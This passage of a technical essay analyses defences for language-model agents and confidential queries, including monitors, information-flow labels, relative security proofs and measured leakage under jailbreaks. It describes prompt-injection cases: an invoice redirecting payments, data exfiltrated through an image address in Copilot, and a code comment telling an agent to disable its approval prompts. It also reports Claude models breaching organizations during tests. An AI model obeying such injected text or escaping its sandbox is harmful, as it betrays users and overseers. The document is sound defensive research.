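Duddu and He describe their *Trusted Model Environment* as the first implementation of the idea. It runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, both in their protected modes. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. Their environment releases free text, so they need other ways to prevent leaks.

1. *Latent adversarial training* makes the model less likely to repeat secrets. An inner search looks for the small change to the model's internal activations that makes it most likely to disclose a secret, and training then lowers that likelihood. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.
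2. A *monitor*, the language model Qwen3-8B, checks each answer for secrets, including paraphrased ones. If its verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.
3. A *paraphraser*, also Qwen3-8B, rewrites the answers that the monitor flags.
4. Padding gives all answers to the same number of queries the same length, so their timing does not depend on the content.

There are three applications. In the first, several parties ask questions about one party's private document. In the second, the parties learn which categories occur in all of their private sets, such as the classes of drugs they all prescribe. In the third, they query a private database. Fetching only the relevant records would show the server which ones matter, so the model reads every record in a fixed order and takes notes. With ordinary retrieval, an observer who saw which records the system accessed had a 63%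 chance of picking out a relevant one, and the full scan lowers this to 5%.

Duddu and He used public datasets and tried three kinds of queries. Ordinary queries test for accidental leaks. Adversarial queries use two known methods of making models break their rules: AutoDAN, which generates innocent-looking prompts, and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. Indirect queries ask the model to describe or spell out a secret.

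The table gives the ranges across the three models. Accuracy is an F1 score, and leakage is the share of outputs that reveal a listed secret, verbatim or in paraphrase.

| Application | Version | Accuracy | Leakage, adversarial | Leakage, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Bare model | 0.64–0.81 | 59–100% | 49–66% |
| Document | Full system | 0.62–0.80 | 1–3% | 2–5% |
| Sets | Bare model | 0.68–0.78 | 49–100% | 15–64% |
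| Sets | Full system | 0.64–0.69 | 2–4% | 3–4% |
| Database | Bare model | 0.64–0.69 | 80–100% | 67–100% |
| Database | Full system | 0.62–0.67 | 0–3% | 1–5% |

Running the bare models inside the protected hardware did almost nothing on its own to keep secrets out of their answers. The accuracy loss was small except for Gemma on the sets, where the score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On two unrelated multiple-choice benchmarks, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

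Adversarial training did not help against every attack. In the database application, it raised Gemma's leakage under indirect queries from 67% to 89%, and only the monitor and the paraphraser brought it down to 5%. Duddu and He also report that queries optimised to get past the monitor were ineffective against the trained models.

The model alone answers a question about a document in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds, so an answer without a leak takes 10.5 to 11.8 seconds, and one that needs rewriting takes about 40 seconds. Hashing the weights takes about a minute and is done only once, and hardware attestation adds at most 0.13% to the running time in this application. The database scan is the slowest part. At 1.9 seconds per record, scanning 1,000 records takes 32 minutes, and Duddu and He call scanning more than 100,000 records prohibitive.

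### Low measured leakage and a simulation proof

A simulation proof for the document application would need a simulator that works for every document, given only the agreed answer. Duddu and He measured how often a detector found a listed secret in the answers to the queries they tried. These rates could be close to zero even if the system leaked in ways that a simulation proof would rule out.

For example, one of their documents says that religious writing was translated from Latin, and its secrets include the place name Mercia. Suppose an attacker gets the model to answer "Latin" if the document mentions Mercia and "latin" if it does not. Neither answer contains a secret, so the measured leakage is zero. Both are also scored as correct, because the scoring ignores capital letters. Yet each answer reveals one bit about the document. A simulator that knows only the correct answer must guess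 which spelling to use. An environment that includes Mercia half the time can therefore distinguish the real system from the ideal one with an advantage of one half.

The measurement also depends on the list of secrets. Duddu and He used a program to find names of people, places, dates and times, email addresses and phone numbers. If the program misses a secret, the training and the monitor do not protect it, and the test does not count its disclosure. Duddu and He therefore describe their leakage figures as lower bounds. The firm would have to add amounts and account numbers to these categories. Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, so the test did not measure how the system behaves when a correct answer would disclose one.

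A separate copy of Qwen3-8B judged whether answers revealed secrets without quoting them. To avoid bias, Duddu and He chose a judge from outside the three model families they tested, but the monitor is also Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B fails to recognise a certain kind of hint, the monitor lets it through and the judge does not count it. Matching the answers against the exact text of the secrets avoids this problem but detects only literal leaks.

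The document test used 100 documents. By the 3/n rule, even finding no leaks across 100 independent documents would only bound the leakage rate at 3%, and only for the attacks tried.

Duddu and He acknowledge that their guarantees are empirical. Scanning the database in a fixed order provides something closer to a proof, because the order does not depend on the query, whatever the model writes in its notes. But the length of the notes may still reveal some information, a problem Duddu and He leave to future work.

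### The comparison with random oracles

Cryptographers have long relied on one idealisation that they cannot fully justify, so it is tempting to treat a trusted model the same way. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Define the task in a world where everyone, including the attacker, can query the same perfectly random function, the *random oracle*.
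2. Design a protocol for that world.
3. Prove that it is secure there.
4. Replace the random oracle with a concrete hash function.

The proof covers the protocol only when it uses the random oracle. Bellare and Rogaway call replacing the oracle with a hash function a heuristic that they trust from experience, and they require the protocol to be independent of that hash function.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that a protocol that is secure with a random oracle can fail completely when a hash function replaces the oracle. They begin with a single hash function f and a protocol in which a party sends a message m to the oracle and reveals its secret if the reply equals f(m). A random oracle almost never gives that reply, so the protocol is secure. If f replaces the oracle, the party always reveals its secret.

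This protocol is designed to fail for one particular function. Such cases can be ruled out by choosing the function at random from a large family after the protocol is fixed, and publishing a short description s of the chosen function f_s. The attack then uses s itself. A pair (x, y) is *bad* if y is the output of the function described by x on the input x. It is infeasible to find an x that forms a bad pair with a random oracle's reply, but when f_s replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit s, because (s, f_s(s)) is a bad pair.

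A signature scheme that reveals its key when it receives such an x is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every function in the family. Canetti and colleagues also construct signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every efficient family of functions. They can alter almost any scheme to have this flaw without making it less secure with a random oracle.

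Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi describe these schemes as "unnatural" and do not claim that schemes in use have the problem. They disagree about how much the method is still worth. Canetti concludes that it is a bad abstraction, partly because an attack on the real scheme no longer implies that the attacker can solve a hard mathematical problem. Goldreich accepts it only as a sanity check that can rule out some bad designs. Halevi considers it a useful engineering tool, and would rather see standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs than on schemes without them. Such a proof excludes the attacks that would succeed even if the hash function were perfectly random, and he argues that these are often the easiest to find.

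Practitioners have mostly sided with Halevi, because the method gives efficient protocols and the known failures are contrived. In 2025, researchers published a new attack on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which uses a hash function to turn an interactive proof into a single message. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and unlikely to lead to practical attacks. Judson and Feigenbaum say that nobody can rigorously settle whether such a heuristic is good enough, so experts decide whether to accept it through a social process.

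The analogy with a trusted model holds for the first three steps. The two customers can assume a perfect third party, design their protocol around it and look for attacks that would work even then. They would find, for example, that they need to limit the number of queries. As with Goldreich's sanity check, a protocol that fails with a perfect third party will also fail with a language model.

The last step is much harder to justify for a model than for a hash function. A hash function is supposed to imitate a random function, which has an exact definition, but there is no exact definition of a perfect judge of whether two invoices describe the same delivery. The independence requirement is also hard to meet, because the prompt is part of the protocol and developers usually adjust it until a particular model gives good answers.

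Standard hash functions and language models differ most in their record of past attacks. Halevi argues that each year without a published attack makes it less likely that schemes with random-oracle proofs have hidden flaws. This evidence accumulates because a standard hash function stays the same for many years. Vendors replace language models far more often, and each new model needs new tests. The attacks on models are also not contrived. Using existing methods, Duddu and He got two of their three bare models to reveal secrets from a document in every adversarial test.

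## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

Some guarantees require no assumptions about the model's answers. The earlier limit on how much a two-valued answer can reveal is one example. Another is that the payment checks keep money from reaching a supplier's accomplice. Engineers can design whole systems around such proofs.

### Every function the model might be

The firm's bound on wrong payments was an average over invoices from D and over the model's randomness. The alternative puts "for all" in front of the model itself:

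for every function m and every invoice x: the action that the code takes, given x and m(x), obeys the rules.

These guarantees hold for any function m in place of the tested model M, whether m reads its input perfectly, is broken or was written by the attacker. For an agent that acts in many steps, m receives the whole history and returns the next proposed action.

The code that enforces the rules is a *reference monitor*, through which every proposed action must pass. It has to be outside the model because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data, so the data can override it. The monitor must also cover every path to an effect, resist tampering and be verifiable.

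Let Φ be a condition that must always hold, such as "every payment so far went to a registered account". The proof that Φ holds is usually an induction over the steps of a run.

1. Φ holds at the start, when the system has paid nobody.
2. The monitor carries out an action only if Φ will still hold afterwards.
3. Nothing except the monitor can change the state.

Φ therefore holds after every step, whatever the model proposes. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) states a theorem of this form for every finite run of an adversarial model. It uses a logic solver for the check in step 2. The solver looks for a state that is consistent with the current state, the action and Φ. Finding one is enough only if the action fully determines the next state. Otherwise, the solver has to show that no possible next state violates Φ.

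The filter in Villa and colleagues' dual construction was a second model, so the theorem had to include a term for its failure rate. A monitor written in ordinary code adds no such term once it is proved correct.

### The wrong payments that remain

Suppose the firm's monitor pays only registered suppliers, only into the account on file, and at most €10,000 per invoice. Then no payment can go to an unregistered account. But the model can still name the wrong registered supplier or return the wrong amount, and a supplier can send the same invoice twice or bill for goods that never arrived. With 10,000 invoices a month, these rules alone allow up to €100 million in wrong payments each month.

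Further rules lower this figure. If suppliers sign their invoices digitally, the monitor can require the payee to be the signer. It can also keep a list of paid invoice numbers to block repeat payments, and require each payment to fit within an open purchase order. If open orders total €3 million, no model can cause payments of more than €3 million, and all the money goes to suppliers the firm has ordered from. The firm can still overpay a supplier within the limit of an order, or pay for goods that never arrived.

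The model's error rate now determines how much work the clerks have. If the model returns the wrong payee on 2% of invoices, the monitor stops 200 payments a month. If the model is always wrong, clerks process all 10,000 invoices, but the guarantee still holds. The monitor cannot detect a wrong amount that fits within an order, so the firm still needs its statistical contract for those errors.

### Labels that follow the data

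The firm can write its payment rules in terms of the payee and the amount. Such rules are harder to write for an agent that can read mail, search files and send messages, because whether a call is safe often depends on where its arguments came from. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to every value and computes the label of each new value from the labels of the values it depends on.

The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. A value that depends on both trusted and untrusted data is labeled U. Suppose the firm's agent looks up one account number in the register, where numbers are labeled T, and copies another from an invoice, where they are labeled U. If a model reads both and returns an account number, the result is labeled U, because nobody can tell which number influenced it. A rule that requires a T label on the account then allows a payment only to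 the number that came straight from the register.

Labels can also record who may read a value. If only the firm and supplier A may read one price list, and only the firm and supplier B may read another, then only the firm may read a summary of both.

The goal is *noninterference*:

if two runs start with the same trusted data, they produce the same trusted outputs, whatever the untrusted data.

To achieve it, the labels have to track how data affects the program's decisions as well as where the data is copied. Suppose a program pays B if the invoice contains the word "urgent" and A otherwise. Both names are trusted constants, but the invoice's text determines who is paid. Everything the program does because of a condition must therefore carry that condition's label.

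### CaMeL and FIDES

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice can therefore change the value of a variable, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

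CaMeL checks policies only when the plan reaches a tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker that checks the whole plan before it starts. One of their example rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would stop every payment in the firm's system, because the amount always comes from the invoice. The firm needs a rule that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount within a limit.

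FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), can express such rules. It hides an untrusted tool result in a variable whenever reading the result would taint the planning model's conversation. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its content.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without protection and none against FIDES with its policies. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks without attacks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent.

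Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy* rather than the stronger property of noninterference, because noninterference would forbid almost every call that writes to a public place once the agent has read a secret. Explicit secrecy prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public place, but an attacker who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something about the data.

### The LLMbda calculus

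*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for a whole programming language. The language, called the LLMbda calculus, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. A program can send a message to a model, receive the reply, hold a side conversation and discard it, or clear the conversation. A reply can be code, which the interpreter then runs.

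Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The conversation's label combines the labels of all its messages. Any code in the model's reply runs under that label. So once an untrusted invoice is in the conversation, everything the model's next piece of code computes is untrusted, however harmless it looks.

Such tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has a version of a leak that researchers have known since the 1970s:

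1. Set the variables *rich* and *tmp* to true.
2. If the secret balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is still true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email.

The email goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to *rich*, so *rich* keeps its public label and the policy allows the email. In LLMbda, the conversation is the only state that can change, and the interpreter stops any run in which code that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation.

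The interpreter is a Lean program that takes the model as an argument, which Garby and colleagues call an *oracle*. For an oracle o, o(i, c) is its reply to request number i when the conversation so far is c. The proofs allow any reply, so the oracle does not have to be trusted. In use, the oracle is a network call to a real model. Garby and colleagues also prove that, if each reply follows the model's distribution, running the interpreter with a randomly drawn oracle gives exactly the probabilities that the language's definition specifies.

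Since replies are random, the main theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in data hidden from an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be their probabilities of producing the visible outcome q. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are *compatible*:

there is an ω with μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be equal, but otherwise they may differ. Suppose the agent pays A with probability 0.6 when given one invoice, pays B with probability 0.3 when given another, and stops otherwise in both cases. These probabilities are compatible because 0.6 + 0.3 is below 1. An agent could produce them by choosing the payee at random before it reads the invoice, then blocking some payments depending on what the invoice contains. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would not be compatible because they sum to more than 1. An attacker who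 controls only untrusted data can therefore stop a trusted payment but cannot redirect it.

The proof constructs ω from a modified interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer. Skipping never lowers the probability of a visible outcome, because skipped code cannot get stuck. The two runs differ only in what the interpreter skips, so skipping makes them identical, and ω is their common distribution.

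Noninterference would stop the firm from paying any amount that comes from an invoice, so LLMbda includes an *endorse* operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing data cannot leak secrets, but not that it preserves integrity. A program can limit the damage by endorsing only a choice from a short list. For example, if the list has eight categories, an attacker controls at most three bits.

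### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues wrote Randori, an agent in LLMbda, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent writes a plan, including any endorsements, and runs it on real data only after getting it to work on artificial data.

The evaluation paired each of 16 tasks with each of 9 attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models. Two of the 1,296 runs ended in a successful attack. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so the other 47 pairs are more informative. The table shows the results for those 47 pairs with two of the models.

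| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 134 of 134 |
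| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 141 of 141 |

Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks. The uncertainty is large because there were only 16 different tasks. For GPT-5.2, the 95% intervals are 56% to 94% for Randori and 11% to 64% for CaMeL.

CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 attacks in the benchmark even without its policy checks, so the results provide little evidence about the value of the labels. The argument for LLMbda's security therefore depends on its theorems.

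### Why attacks succeed against a system with a sound proof

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attack replaces the file with a different payment request. Randori's plan had endorsed the file's content, so the theorem no longer protected the payment. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the attack but cannot do the task. Accounts payable is similar, because the supplier writes the invoice and the firm wants the invoice to determine the amount.

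Other attacks succeed by causing effects that the policy doesn't cover. FIDES lets an agent send a Slack message in an untrusted context if the message contains no link and reveals nothing confidential. One of AgentDojo's attacks tries to make the agent send such a message. An email can also make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The agent then sends it to the planned recipient, so only the text is wrong.

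The scoring can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even though the policy blocked the tool call. Garby and colleagues mention a CaMeL run that failed because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the text that the benchmark searches for.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

If the task itself gives untrusted content some influence, noninterference is too strict. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting violates it by design. The definition in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore uses a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but with a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent is *relatively secure* if

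for every two agent runs r₁ and r₂ with the same attacker content but different visible actions,
there are two reference runs v₁ and v₂ that also have the same attacker content as each other and different visible actions, where v₁ has the secrets of r₁ and v₂ has those of r₂.

The reference runs also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the runs they match, but the attacker may send them different content. Suppose an email that is not a meeting request contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model sends it. This is not a violation, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar in a reference run. If the model also sends a password reset code, that is a violation, because no email causes a reference run to send one.

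Because the reference runs can use different content, the definition accepts an agent that reveals a whole secret even when the reference only confirms or rejects guesses. A stricter version, *uniform* relative security, rules this out by requiring the content in the reference runs to depend only on the content in the agent's runs, and not on the secrets.

The main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure behind a *fence*. A fence is a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. The proof matches the two agents step by step.

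1. When the agent takes a step of the plan, the reference takes the same step. Their monitors are in the same state, so they give the same answer.
2. When the model obeys an injected instruction, the agent requests a call that is not in the plan. This can happen only after an untrusted read, so the monitor has already withdrawn the tool. It refuses without changing its state, and the reference waits.

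Every agent run therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, attacker content and visible calls, so any leak in the agent run also occurs in the reference run. In cryptographic simulation, a simulator has to generate the messages an attacker sees, but here it is enough to match the steps of the two runs.

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker does not see refusals or timing. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents, some of which model common defences.

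| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| Withdraw it after that read | Leaks data from the agent's memory |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before the read | Secure |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends after the read | Leaks, because the injected message can go first |
| User approves the use of a tool | Leaks |
| User approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker sees timing |
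| Mark untrusted text so that the model ignores instructions in it | Leaks unless the model respects the marks |
| CaMeL-style labels | Secure unless the attacker sees refusals |
| CaMeL-style labels, with a plan that branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks |

An agent can get a secure verdict without being useful. The example with CaMeL-style labels also blocks the honest reply, and a monitor that refuses every call is always secure. The last row models CaMeL's normal mode. Its strict mode also tracks conditions and should close this leak, but there is no proof of that yet.

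The definition covers leaks but not unwanted actions. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) adds *relative integrity*. Whenever untrusted content can change what the agent does, the reference must be able to produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions, possibly after reading different content. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent has to pay an invoice from Bob. If the invoice says "also pay Mallory £1000", an agent that obeys fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. If it says "change the payee to Mallory", an agent that obeys passes, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as the payee.

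Relative integrity alone would therefore let a supplier redirect a payment to an accomplice, as would an ideal functionality that trusts the payee named on the page. A register of suppliers in the monitor that both agents share prevents this.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long used the same idea for machines. Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the machine most of the time. A switch transfers control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could not keep it safe. The complex controller can be a neural network, since the safety proof does not depend on its quality.

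If a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and the verified controller can brake at 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. The switch checks the situation ten times a second, and the learned controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and it would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The switch must therefore take control if the obstacle is less than 42.8 metres away.

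The condition Φ is now "the verified controller can still stop in time", and the induction is the same as for payments. The car still stops in time if the learned controller is poor, but the ride is less comfortable because the switch intervenes more often.

The switch needs a reliable measurement of speed and distance. Simplex alone would therefore not solve the problem of the taxiing aircraft, where the neural network estimates the position. If the switch used the same estimate, an error in it would affect both the switch and the controller.

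### Algorithms with predictions

When the goal is to keep a cost low rather than to avoid unsafe states, an algorithm can use a prediction and still limit how much a wrong one raises the cost. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for €1 a day or buy them for €B, but does not know how many days n the season will last. The best cost in hindsight is the smaller of n and B. Without a prediction, the skier can rent for B − 1 days and then buy, which costs less than twice the optimum.

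Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, add a model that predicts the length of the season. The skier picks a number L between 0 and 1, where a smaller L means more trust in the model. If the model predicts at least B days, the skier buys at the start of day L · B. Otherwise, the skier buys at the start of day B/L. (Assume that both are whole numbers.)

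Suppose the prediction is right. In a long season, the skier pays less than L · B in rent and then B for the skis, so the total is less than 1 + L times the optimum. In a short season, the skier only rents, which is optimal.

Now suppose the model predicts a long season and the season is short. If it ends before day L · B, the skier has only rented and has paid the optimum. If it ends later, the skier has paid less than (1 + L) · B, while the optimum is at least L · B. The ratio is below

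(1 + L)/L = 1 + 1/L.

If the model predicts a short season and the season is long, the skier pays less than B/L in rent and at most B for the skis. The optimum is B, so the ratio is again below 1 + 1/L.

With L = 0.1, the skier pays at most 1.1 times the optimum after a right prediction and 11 times after a wrong one. The limit of 11 holds for any model. A statistical contract can supplement it. If the prediction is on the wrong side of B with probability 1%, the expected ratio is at most

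0.99 · 1.1 + 0.01 · 11 = 1.199.

If the seasons change and the contract fails, the skier loses the 1.199 but keeps the 11.

### Premises about the boundary, the rules and the labels

All the proofs about monitors assume that every effect passes through the monitor. Dongol describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email contained instructions for the agent to put the user's data in the address of an image. The user's software then sent the data out when it loaded the image to display the answer. By default, the system of Costa and colleagues treats answers to the user as harmless and checks policies only before tool calls, so it would miss this attack, though they note that it can check answers too. In another attack, a comment in a source file contained instructions for GitHub Copilot's agent to switch off its own approval prompts. A monitor outside the agent's reach would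 not have allowed this.

A guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs still assumes that the boundary around the model holds. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests that were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

The rules can be wrong even when the monitor enforces them perfectly. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* assumes that somebody has correctly translated a request in ordinary language into a formal rule. CaMeLoT can use a language model for this step. If the model leaves out one of the user's requirements, a plan that violates it can still pass the check.

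Labels depend on somebody's judgement about each source. In their evaluation of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a firm cannot list all future attacks. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It read the amounts, which were labelled trusted, found a large one and changed the password. If outsiders can create transactions, they can choose the amounts, so the amounts should be labelled untrusted.

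The firm's register has the same weakness. If a clerk changes a supplier's bank details in response to a fraudster's email, the fraudster's account number gets a trusted label and the monitor will allow payments to it.
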